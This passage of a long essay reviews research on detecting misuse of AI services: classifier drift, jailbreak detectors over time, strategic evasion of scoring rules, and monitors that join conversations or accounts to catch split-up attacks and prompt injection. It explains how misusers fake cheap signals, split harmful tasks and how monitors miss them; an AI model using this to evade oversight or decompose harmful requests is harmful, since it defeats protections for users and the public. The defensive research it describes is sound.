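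The random forest is simpler than the graph network it outperformed, but the result doesn't favor simple formulas, since logistic regression came next to last. The random forest also had information about linked transactions through the 71 summary features, so much of the useful complexity was in the features, as at Facebook.

In one of Maganti's three further controls, GraphSAGE scored 0.29 when trained on the full graph and 0.69 when trained on only the earlier periods. No links in this data set cross from one period to another, so links between old and new transactions can't explain the difference, though Maganti says they do. A more likely cause is a step that rescales the network's internal numbers using averages over all the transactions it processes.

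Another control gave the random forest the features GraphSAGE had learned in addition to its original ones, which lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.70. Adding features from a network that ignored the links instead gave an F1 of 0.68, so the links contributed about 0.02.

When the last control replaced the real links with random ones, GraphSAGE's score rose from 0.29 to 0.38, and Maganti concludes that the real links do harm. But the 0.29 came from the badly trained GraphSAGE, and the properly trained one did much better than a plain neural network without links. The results better support the conclusion that links added little to features that already summarised them.

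All the methods failed after period 42. Around then, the police closed several darknet markets, and the illicit share of transactions fell from 11.1% to 1.8% within one period. A single F1 score for the whole test set hides this failure because it combines results from before and after the closures.

Base-rate drift, to which Maganti attributes the failure, doesn't seem to explain the results for one version of GraphSAGE. Its recall averaged 54% up to period 42 but only 9% afterwards, and base-rate drift alone can't lower recall. By the last period, illicit transactions were back to 11.8% of the total, almost exactly their share in the training data, yet the network caught only 4% of them. The illicit transactions themselves must have changed, perhaps because different people were behind them. Maganti found that the features as a whole had barely changed, but about nine in ten transactions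 are legal, so a change in the illicit ones would hardly affect that measure.

A second study of the same records supports this reading. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour (2026) trained a random forest on periods 1 to 34. Every link-based feature was calculated using only links that existed at the time, to prevent "leakage" of future information into the features.

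| Periods | Illicit share | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 41 | 8.6% | 0.977 | 0.925 |
| 42 to 49 | 4.6% | 0.853 | 0.537 |

Both rows come from after the training period, so the table compares the near future with the more distant future, not a random split with a time-ordered one. Khaleghpour also used the earlier periods to choose settings, which makes the first row look slightly better than it should.

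The lower illicit share explains only some of the fall. Average precision depends on the base rate, but if only the base rate had changed, a threshold with 92.5% precision in the earlier periods would still have had about 86% in the later ones, and the AUC would not have fallen. So within months of training, the features had become worse at telling illicit transactions from legal ones.

### A bank's complex model over four later months

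A complex model can also keep its lead over time. In *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Li and colleagues (2026) return to thieves taking over customers' accounts at Capital One. They used more than 130 million risky sessions from one year, of which less than 0.1% were fraudulent, and kept the last four months for testing. Their model, HERMES, is a transformer that compares each session with earlier ones from the same account, device or network.

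| Model | AUC | Sessions flagged to catch half the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, the bank's current system | 0.803 | 9.7% |
| Plain neural network | 0.803 | 9.4% |
| Graph network | 0.820 | 8.7% |
| Graph network with past fraud in linked sessions | 0.840 | 6.3% |
| HERMES | 0.851 | 5.4% |

HERMES was ahead in each of the four months, and its lead did not shrink. With it, the bank could catch half the fraud while bothering 44% fewer customers. Even so, fewer than 1 in 100 of the sessions it flags would be fraudulent.

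As in the earlier study at the bank, a plain neural network only matched the boosted trees. Adding past fraud in linked sessions produced the largest improvement in the table. Nobody tested a logistic regression this time either, so we can't tell how well a simple formula would have performed over time.

Every day the bank recalculates a set of summaries, such as the fraud rate over the past 7, 30 and 90 days, and HERMES takes them as inputs. This lets the model respond to recent changes in fraud while its weights stay fixed. Adding these summaries cut the share of flagged sessions from 5.8% to 5.5%. A logistic regression could also use them. Last week's fraud rate, for example, has the same value for every session on a given day, so it acts as an intercept that moves with the base rate.

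This works only as fast as the labels arrive. The bank confirms fraud after a delay, so Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues let their models use only the outcomes the bank would have known at the time. An AI company that tests its classifier on past months needs the same rule, because using labels from investigations that finished later will lead it to overestimate how well the classifier would have kept up.

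The Bitcoin and bank results conflict less than they seem to. At the bank, the links carry information about confirmed fraud from earlier sessions, which the bank's old system did not use. In the Bitcoin data, no link connects to an earlier period, and the ordinary features already summarise the neighbours. The Bitcoin data also include a police crackdown, while nothing comparable is known to have happened during the bank's four months.

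### Retraining and drift alarms

The obvious answer to drift is to retrain. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared never retraining, retraining continually, and retraining only when an alarm goes off. They tested these strategies on malware because it changes constantly. The classifiers had to distinguish five families of Android malware, with each family's samples sorted by date and split into batches of 50.

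Their best alarm needs no labels. It draws a boundary around most of the samples in one batch and counts how many samples in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of outsiders to insiders changes by more than a set amount, the alarm goes off and the researchers retrain. These are the average results for a small neural network:

| When the researchers retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
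|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| When the alarm went off | 94.9% | 65% |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |

The alarm preserved most of the benefit of constant retraining with about a third of the work. Results in real use would probably be worse, because Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples and judged the alarms by their best settings. Each classifier also learned from only 60 samples, so the one they never retrained had little training data from the start. Recognising a family of malware is also easier than deciding whether a program is harmful at all.

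An alarm that monitors only the features can also go off when the classifier still works, or fail to go off when it doesn't. In the student example, most accounts would look different, but the classifier's probabilities would still be right. The classifiers stopped working after the Bitcoin crackdown, even though the features as a whole looked much the same.

Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested how well alarms predict a loss of accuracy. They trained a small decision tree on each two-month window of Windows malware and measured how much its rules had changed since the previous window. Their best measure had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy in the next window, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81 across families. An established alarm averaged 0.23. In a test against harmless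 programs, using two-week windows, the best correlation was only 0.11. A company could use such an alarm as a reason to check a sample of accounts, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has held up.

Retraining on a schedule also has limits. When Kalný and colleagues trained a new tree every two months to separate each family from harmless programs, accuracy stayed around 98% for four families but fell to 60% for another in the middle of the year. The trees used only 10 of 2,568 available features. This family may have changed in ways that those ten features did not capture. If so, retraining on them would not have helped.

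For AI services, the best evidence is about single messages. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining the detector every week cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The results were the same whether people or the detector itself labelled the new messages. Training on its own labels could easily have reinforced the detector's mistakes, but these jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to recognise most new versions before they changed much further.

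This success depends on how much labelled data the detector starts with. When Piet and colleagues gave it one week of labelled data instead of a month, and allowed a false positive rate of 1%, it performed slightly worse with weekly retraining on its own labels than with no retraining. The retrained detector also did badly on attacks unlike any it had seen, catching 10% and 14% of the successful jailbreaks of two automatically generated types. An AI company would still need people to label some messages and to review a random sample of accounts for new kinds of misuse.

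### Do simple models age better?

One argument that simple formulas hold up better as misuse changes is that they learn fewer fragile patterns. Hand expected the broad differences between classes to outlast the details. Boosted trees might learn from a single scam network that new accounts with a spike in activity and messages in two particular languages are dangerous. When the network disappears, the pattern becomes useless or starts to flag innocent people. A logistic regression without interaction terms can't learn such a combination.

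Simple formulas are also quick to refit, because they need fewer cases than boosted trees. This matters most when misuse has just changed and the company has few new cases. But tabular foundation models reduce this advantage, because an analyst can update one by giving it a table of recent accounts, without retraining it.

Recalibration is quicker still, and it favours neither side. The usual method takes the old score z and fits two numbers, a and c, to recent accounts:

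new z = a + c × z

Here a corrects for a change in the base rate, and c corrects scores that have become too extreme or too cautious. The old score can come from a logistic regression or a neural network. As long as c is positive, recalibration keeps the accounts in the same order, so it can't fix a ranking that has become inaccurate. In the Bitcoin data, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the GraphSAGE version had an F1 score of only 0.07 after the crackdown, compared with 0.44 before. Maganti recommends retraining on recent labels instead, but did not test this. Retraining might have been difficult, since only 0.3% of the transactions in one period were illicit.

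The main argument against simple models, that they rely on a fixed list of features, also applies to boosted trees that use the same features. If an analyst wrote the list before agents existed, it doesn't cover what an agent does on other websites, so either kind of model may miss misuse by agents. This is a reason to update the features and to have a language model read some of the accounts.

Only the jailbreak study tested a simple and a complex classifier on the same data with and without retraining. Piet and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole language model with training only a final classification layer on top of it, which is close to a probe. These are the shares of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1%:

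| Retraining | Whole model | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | 0.2% | 4.4% |

Without retraining, the simpler classifier did worse than the complex one. When both were retrained every week on correct labels, they did equally well. When the simpler one was retrained on its own labels, it did worse than with no retraining, probably because it made more mistakes and then trained on them. The researchers ran the simpler version only once, and the difference in the table's first row could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the table suggests that simplicity protects against drift.

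The other studies don't suggest that simple formulas do better on later data either. Logistic regression ranked near the bottom on later Bitcoin transactions, and the linear model ranked last on the industrial data. Simple formulas may still lose less accuracy over time than complex ones. But if one classifier's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.85 while another's falls from 0.82 to 0.80, the company should still use the first, because its AUC is still higher. A company can find out which is better by training both on accounts up to June and testing them on each month from July to December, with and without monthly refitting. It should also recheck its thresholds after each refit, as it would after updating a model that a probe reads.

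People can edit a short formula, an advantage that none of these studies measured. The company knows the launch date of its agent product months ahead. On that day, before any new labels arrive, an analyst can lower the weight on activity spikes for customers who use the agent and keep it the same for everyone else. Boosted trees have no single weight for spikes that an analyst could change.

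## When users change their behaviour to avoid being flagged

The fourth premise is that users do not react to the score. A patient's age stays the same whether or not a hospital uses it to predict heart attacks, but a fraudster who keeps losing accounts will change whatever seems to be getting them caught. The classifier causes this change, unlike drift, which would happen even if the company had never built a classifier.

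*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this kind of evasion as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other then disguises harmful cases by changing their features. Each change reduces what the second player gains from the disguise, and that player gives up when the disguise would bring a net loss. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling drift don't solve this problem, because they allow for data that changes over time but not for data that changes in response to the classifier.

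They tested the idea on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. Their ordinary filter, naive Bayes, adds up the evidence from each word, so it is a weighted sum much like logistic regression. They then simulated spammers who knew exactly how the filter worked and could either add as many as 20 words or swap words for synonyms.

| Filter | What the spammers did | Spam missed (of 481) | Real messages blocked (of 2,412) |
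|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Expects disguises | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swapped words | 408 | 2 |
| Expects disguises | Swapped words | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammers would have turned into the message it is checking. This undid all the damage from added words and most of the damage from synonyms, but only because the researchers gave the filter the spammers' method and exactly how burdensome each change was for them, which no company knows about the people misusing its own system.

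When spammers kept changing the words they added to their messages and the filter kept adapting, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The added words became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the same words then looked innocent again. As a result, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels.

### What it costs to get under the threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) named the field and set out its standard model, a two-move game. The company first publishes a classifier. Each user, knowing the classifier, then changes their features if they would gain more from the better outcome than they would lose by making the change.

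The linear case takes only a few lines. Suppose the company flags every account whose weighted sum is above a threshold, and one misuser's account is above it by d. Changing a feature by one unit costs the misuser c and lowers the sum by the feature's weight, w. To get down to the threshold using that feature alone, the misuser must change it by d/w units, which costs

c × d / w

Here are two features for an account that is 2 points above the threshold:

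| Feature | Weight | Cost per unit | Change needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to fake | 2 | 10 | 1 unit | 10 |
| Cheap to fake | 1 | 1 | 2 units | 2 |

The misuser changes the cheap feature. Mixing the two would only waste money, because removing a point from the score costs 5 with the costly feature and 1 with the cheap one. (With yes-or-no signals, which nobody can change by half a unit, the misuser looks for the cheapest set of signals whose weights add up to at least d.)

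A feature that is easy to avoid stops predicting misuse once misusers avoid it, however well it did in past data, because they no longer show it more often than innocent users do.

How many misusers avoid being flagged depends on how much they want to keep their accounts. If avoiding a flag is worth 5 to each of them, anyone less than 5 points above the threshold will change the feature that is easier to change. If the formula contained only the feature that is harder to change, only those less than 1 point above the threshold would change it.

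The company can keep the easily changed feature but cut its weight from 1 to 0.2. Removing a point through that feature then also takes 5 units of effort, so users no longer have an easier way to lower their scores. Because of the flat maximum, the company loses little accuracy by doing this. If the two features are standardised and correlate at 0.5, scores with weights of (2, 0.2) correlate at 0.97 with scores that use the original weights of (2, 1). Even if the features are uncorrelated, the figure is 0.93. The company would lose much more accuracy if the easily changed feature were also the best predictor.

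Hardt and colleagues go further. They prove that, with the linear costs they assume, the weights of the best rule should be proportional to the costs, and labelled data are needed only to set the threshold. The way they define cost explains why a feature's predictive value doesn't affect its weight. In their game, users want a high score, and savings on one feature offset the cost of increasing another. Suppose the costs per unit are 10 and 1. A user can lower the costly feature by one unit and raise the other by ten at no net cost. With weights of 2 and 1, this raises the score by 8 points. Only weights proportional to the costs prevent such gains.

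Real misusers rarely get such refunds, so predictive value should still count. Hardt and colleagues' experiment supports this. They simulated how spammers would respond, using 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Their rule beat an ordinary linear classifier once there was even a little gaming, but mixing the two sets of weights often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

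### Why past accuracy no longer ranks classifiers

Suppose that on last year's accounts, boosted trees catch 90% of misusers and a logistic regression on a few hard-to-fake signals catches 70%, with the same false positive rate. After the company starts banning people, half of the misusers the trees would have caught find an easy way to avoid being flagged, but only a tenth of those the regression would have caught do. The trees now catch 45% and the regression 63%. The trees would have stayed ahead if fewer than 30% of the misusers they would have caught had escaped. The comparisons on hospital or loan records did not measure what percentage escape, and a test on the company's own past accounts wouldn't either.

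When users try to avoid being flagged, simple formulas have an advantage unrelated to overfitting. An analyst can check how hard each feature in a short list would be to fake and reduce the weights of the easy ones. Boosted trees have no single weight for each feature, so it is much harder to work out the easiest way to evade them. A small change in behaviour can also lower the score sharply if it moves a feature across one of the trees' cut-offs.

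But an engineer can train boosted trees on the same hard-to-fake features and leave out the easy ones. Facebook's classifier is complex, but its features are probably hard to fake, since an abuser has little control over the average age of their friends' accounts. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter was simple, and it failed completely because every feature in it was easy to fake. The choice of features seems to matter more than the choice of formula here too.

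One advantage of complex classifiers is that outsiders find them harder to work out. If a formula has only three weights, a group that loses many accounts can make a good guess at them. I doubt complexity would protect a company for long, though, because a misuser doesn't need to understand the whole classifier to evade it. They only need to find one easy change that works, and other people can copy it.

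### Keeping the formula secret

Hardt and colleagues write that keeping the workings of a classifier secret "is not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn from its decisions. They accept, however, that some classifiers may need secrecy.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) describes another, less obvious drawback of secrecy. A company that hides its classifier no longer knows what users believe about the classifier, so it can't predict how they will change their behaviour. Nearly all methods for building a classifier that resists gaming assume that users respond to the real one, so these methods can mislead a company whose users are guessing.

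*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) calculates how hiding a classifier from users affects the number of mistakes a company makes in the worst case. In the paper's model, users can't see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes how slowly they forget. In some situations the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In others it grows with the number of starting profiles that users can make look identical.

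These results are a weak argument for publishing a misuse formula. They concern the worst case and assume that some rule would make no mistakes once users had responded to it. They also assume that the company learns each user's true status after every decision, which an AI company rarely does. The standard examples are loan and college applicants, who all want approval and may all adapt. But most innocent users of an AI service never think about their score, so publishing the formula would mainly help misusers.

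A published rule can still work if the measurements are noisy. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which nobody has a reason to change their features even though everyone knows the rule. Without noise, a user just on the wrong side of the threshold can avoid being flagged by making a tiny change. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, shifting a feature by one unit improves the user's chances of escaping by at most about 0.4/σ. If σ is 2 and escaping is worth 5 to the user, a one-unit shift is worth at most 0.2 × 5 = 1, so nobody will make it if the effort outweighs that benefit. Adding noise on purpose is less attractive because it would also flag more innocent people.

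A sensible compromise is to publish which behaviour is forbidden, keep the weights private, and choose them as if misusers knew them. Secrecy then gives some extra protection, but the classifier doesn't fail as soon as someone works out the formula.

### Checking the signals that are easy to fake

Cutting the weight of a cheap signal wastes information about everyone who isn't faking it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, propose checking such signals instead. If a check catches a fake with probability p, and being caught costs the user L, the price of faking becomes

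c × d / w + p × L

In their example, an applicant who is one point short of approval can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6, fake an income at a cost of 0.3, or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs a further 2, with 1 for the lost approval and 1 for a penalty. If checks catch 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking rises to 0.4 for income and 0.3 for assets, so the applicant fakes the assets. If checks catch 40%, the expected costs are 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

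The same arithmetic applies to a misuser who loses only 2 by faking a feature to escape a flag. If checks catch 40% of fakes and being caught means losing another 20, the expected loss rises to 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10, as much as for faking the feature that is harder to fake. On an AI service, a user's claim to be a security researcher could become useful evidence if the company verified some of these claims and punished false ones.

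Checks sometimes lead to false accusations against honest people, and once checks are frequent enough to deter faking, further checks only add to these accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a company that ignores the harm to the falsely accused will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, because checks cost money. Society would be better off with milder penalties and more checks.

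The model assumes that users know how often the company checks, and that detection depends on which feature they fake, not on how much they fake it. It leaves out appeals, and its evidence is proofs and simulations. For an AI company, the weak point is probably L. A ban is a small loss to someone who can open another account in a few minutes, so the company would have to check very often to deter them.

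### Signals that misusers can't give up

Some signals are hard to give up because the misuse depends on them. Hardt and colleagues mention spam that links to malware. The spammer can remove the link, but then the message no longer serves its purpose. A scammer on an AI service can easily change their working hours, but they still need text that persuades victims.

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study a related distinction between features that affect an outcome and features that only predict it. A borrower's income affects whether they can repay a loan, while their education may predict repayment only because it reflects their social background. Applicants who raise their income to get a loan become safer borrowers, but those who get another certificate may improve only their score.

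A bank that uses only causal features can avoid errors entirely if hidden factors affect the outcome only within a limited range of the features and applicants are able to move out of that range. The bank can then set a standard demanding enough that everyone who meets it has really become a good borrower. Without these strong conditions, a classifier trained on past data with only causal features still has a limit on its expected loss after people adapt. Góis and colleagues prove that no such limit exists if the classifier also uses non-causal features.

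Dropping non-causal features discards useful information, so it helps only if people adapt enough. In simulations, the best classifier put less and less weight on the non-causal feature as users became willing to put more effort into changing it. Góis and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data and on real features combined with simulated behaviour, not on people responding to a classifier.

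In misuse detection, a fraudster who stops is the equivalent of a borrower who improves. If someone lowers their score by no longer asking for scam scripts, the company has achieved its aim. This is a reason to prefer features that describe what the user is trying to achieve over features such as working hours or message length. A language model can often supply such descriptions. Misusers can still reword their requests or divide them among accounts, but rewording helps them less if it also makes the answers less useful.

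### Sending doubtful accounts to a reviewer

A company can also keep the classifier from deciding borderline cases. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) prove in *When In Doubt, Abstain* that, for any given classifier, the best use of this option never leaves the company worse off. That is true almost by definition, since the company could choose never to use it.

Users are spread evenly along a scale from −2 to 2. Only those above 0 are genuine, but the company sees only where users appear to be on the scale. Suppose that each user is willing to change their behaviour enough to appear up to one unit higher. The middle column below follows the example, where everyone may adapt. The last column shows what happens if genuine users don't adapt, as most innocent users of an AI service wouldn't.

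| Company's rule | Everyone may adapt | Only misusers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Approve above 0 | 25% of users misjudged | 25% misjudged |
| Approve above 1 | None misjudged | 25% misjudged |
| Approve above 1, reject below −1, review the rest | 25% reviewed | 50% reviewed |

With a threshold of 0, misusers who score between −1 and 0 fake a higher score and get approved. The review rule deters them because they would now have to fake a score of 1, which takes more effort than approval is worth to them. But if everyone can adapt, raising the threshold to 1 works even better, since genuine users raise their scores to meet it and nobody needs a review. Alkarmi and colleagues don't make this comparison because they keep the classifier fixed.

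Reviews become valuable when innocent users don't adapt, because raising the threshold then wrongly rejects a quarter of all users, whom reviewers could clear. But reviews also create a heavy workload when misuse is rare. Half of the users in this example are misusers, whereas with rare misuse nearly everyone in the doubtful range will be innocent. The company would need a cheap first reviewer, such as an LLM judge, and would have to keep the range sent for review narrow.

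### How real users respond

Most of these models assume that users calculate correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with findings from psychology that people fear losses more than they value equal gains, judge outcomes against their own expectations, and exaggerate small probabilities. A company that assumes perfect calculation can err in two directions.

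If users change their behaviour less than the company expects, its correction for evasion will be too large. Suppose it lowers its threshold by one point because it expects misusers to hide one point's worth of evidence. If few of them do, the extra accounts it flags will have odds of misuse up to 2.7 times lower than accounts at the old threshold, and many more of them will be innocent. If users change more than expected, some misusers will escape even the stricter rule. Lv and colleagues' examples come from investing, credit and disease screening. But a fraud group that runs hundreds of accounts may behave more like the calculating user in the older models, because it can try several approaches and keep the one that works.

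Users and companies also keep responding to each other. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model populations of lenders and borrowers who gradually adopt whatever strategies succeed. Lenders tend to become strict, so even good borrowers have to spend effort proving themselves. Better detection of faking reduces this burden, but faster retraining can lead to a state in which faking by unqualified borrowers prevails. This is compatible with the jailbreak study, in which weekly retraining worked well, but it is a reason not to assume that faster is always better.

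None of this work observed misusers changing their behaviour because of a classifier. Even the experiments on real spam used simulated spammers, and Hardt and colleagues describe their cost figures as "rather arbitrary". Anthropic found people splitting up weapons work to hide its purpose, so misusers do adapt, but nobody has published how much effort it takes them to fake particular signals on an AI service. The jailbreak detector that got worse over nine months may have done so partly because misusers adapted to it, but its data can't separate this from ordinary drift.

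A company could run an experiment to separate misusers' reactions to bans from other causes of a signal's decline. It would use a new signal in ban decisions for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and only record it for the other half. It would also review random samples from both halves in the same way to find misusers. If the share of misusers showing the signal fell from 60% to 20% in the first half but only to 55% in the second, most of the first half's fall would be a reaction to the bans. The test would understate the reaction if misusers had accounts in both halves or shared advice, because their behaviour would then change in both.

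## When misuse is spread across several accounts

The fifth premise is that the account is the right unit to score. In a hospital's table, one row contains everything recorded about one patient. On an AI service, one person can have many accounts or split a task across dozens of conversations, and then no single row contains all the evidence.

OpenAI missed a link between two accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case. It banned the future attacker's account in June 2025, and it has a system for spotting banned users who come back. But it found the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public, as its vice president of global policy disclosed in a letter to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). The letter doesn't describe what the second account contained, so we can't tell whether reading the two together would have changed the company's decision.

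### Why no formula can fix the wrong row

Suppose a harmful task has three parts, each of which is ordinary work on its own. One misuser does each part from a different account, while thousands of innocent customers do just one of the parts.

| Row | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser's account 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuser's account 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misuser's account 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
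| An innocent customer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuser's accounts joined | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier gives identical rows identical scores, so it must score the misuser's account 1 the same as the innocent customer's account. This is true of both logistic regression and boosted trees, and more training data would not help. Once the company joins the three accounts, counting the parts of the harmful task separates the misuser from the customers. In practice, each part often leaves a weak trace, so a good classifier may still catch some of the misuse without joining the accounts.

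Treating each account as a separate case also distorts training and testing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A table of those accounts has about 24,000 positive rows but covers only three campaigns. Suppose another 100 people each misuse the service from one account. A classifier that flags all 24,000 accounts and none of the 100 catches 99.6% of the misusing accounts but only 3 of the 103 culprits.

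One prompt typical of these campaigns asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request an honest customer might also make. The pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also used data outside the prompts, such as IP addresses and request metadata, to trace the campaigns.

### Joining one user's conversations

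Conversations are easier to join than accounts, because the company already knows which user ID each one belongs to. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe a detector that keeps a list of what each user has obtained from the model. A language model reads the assistant's side of each conversation and answers yes or no for every item on a list of capabilities, such as a fake login page. The detector merges the answers from all m conversations:

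V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ

Experts decide in advance which items each kind of attack requires. Once a single conversation has produced an item, the detector marks it "yes" permanently. It flags a user who has collected enough of the items for an attack, counting each one equally, much as Burgess counted parole factors.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios covering phishing and the making of incendiary weapons. All three detectors used the same language model.

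| What the detector uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 96% | 45% | 61% |
| The 20 messages most similar to known attacks | 95% | 72% | 82% |
| Magnet's list of capabilities | 95% | 75% | 84% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across conversations at all. The percentages imply that Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks and the 20-message detector caught 121.

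They also imply that Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%, which would be far too many on a service where misuse is rare. Some of the scenarios counted as harmless were failed attacks, because Magnet measures what a user obtained and not what they tried to do. A company would probably want to know about failed attacks too.

Magnet never removes an item from its list, so harmless conversations cannot hide an attack, but innocent users may slowly fill the list. Suppose an attack needs three items, and each appears independently in 1% of a web developer's conversations. After 300 conversations, the developer has an 86% chance of having collected all three. Using highly specific items or counting only those from recent months would reduce this problem. *Magnet* tested the effect of adding harmless conversations, but not over years of professional work.

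Magnet also works only within one user ID. Isak and Dressman leave detecting misuse across several accounts to future work, and suggest linking accounts by details that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods and devices.

### What to ask about a longer history

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested the simpler approach of giving a language model judge everything a user has written and asking whether it shows misuse. The judge's recall roughly halved on a set of attacks that were visible only across conversations, although the whole history fitted easily into the model's context window. Recall fell about as much for a judge that read each conversation separately. Only a judge that received the 50 most suspicious fragments kept its recall. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and judges from a single model family, but it suggests that selecting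 evidence can matter more than having all of it.

The question also matters. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 conversations involving two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. In the other, called prompt injection, the user is innocent, but an email or web page that the AI system reads contains a malicious instruction. These are the AUCs for three ways of using the same language model as a judge:

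| What the judge reads | What it rates | Split tasks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message | The assistant's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The conversation so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The conversation so far | The assistant's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

In the middle row, the judge has more history than in the top row and answers a different question. It detects split tasks better but prompt injection much worse. The added history did not cause that drop, because in the bottom row the judge has the same history as in the middle row, rates the action instead of the intent, and does better than the top row on both kinds of misuse.

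The collapse results from how Pramod and colleagues define a harmless case. In their harmless prompt-injection conversations, the assistant reads the malicious instruction and refuses it. The two classes therefore contain the same malicious text and differ only in the assistant's actions, so a judge that looks for bad intent anywhere in the conversation finds it in both.

All of these were single conversations, so the results apply to accounts only by analogy. Still, a company that adds up signs of malicious intent over an account's history could ban people for receiving malicious emails. It should record whether each suspicious instruction came from the user or from something the assistant read.

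### Joining requests from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts while they are still arriving. It works in four steps:

1. A language model gives each new request, together with its conversation so far, a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor puts the request into groups with similar content, or starts a new group if nothing is close enough.
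3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the k highest scores.
4. If the sum passes a threshold and at least k earlier requests have reached a minimum score, an LLM judge reads the evidence together and allows or refuses the new request. The judge also checks any new request that looks highly suspicious by itself.

Suppose k is 5 and the threshold is 2. If five requests from five accounts each score 0.45, their scores add up to 2.25, so the judge reads them. A monitor that flagged single requests above 0.8 would flag none of them. Harmless requests in the same group would lower an average score but do not lower this sum.

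This sum is an equal-weight formula, the kind Dawes defended. So a simple way of combining scores can work once the company applies it to the right unit, here a group of similar requests. The complex parts are the language models that score and judge the requests and the embedding model that groups them. Brown and colleagues did not compare the sum with fitted weights or a neural network, so a more complex rule might do better.

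To test the monitor, the researchers had one language model split difficult hacking exercises into small tasks for other models. They hid the resulting conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, taken from records of coding and web-browsing agents. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but judged each conversation separately. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

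| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The grouping monitor also caught campaigns earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor, a drop of about 30%. Part of that drop arises because the grouping monitor caught more campaigns (85.0% against 68.3%), and Brown and colleagues counted a missed campaign as running to its full length.

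The monitor that groups requests took hardly any longer than the standard monitor on about 99% of requests. It compares each new request with the centres of the groups instead of with every earlier request, and it rarely calls the judge. With a million earlier requests in 5,000 groups, for example, it makes only 5,000 comparisons.

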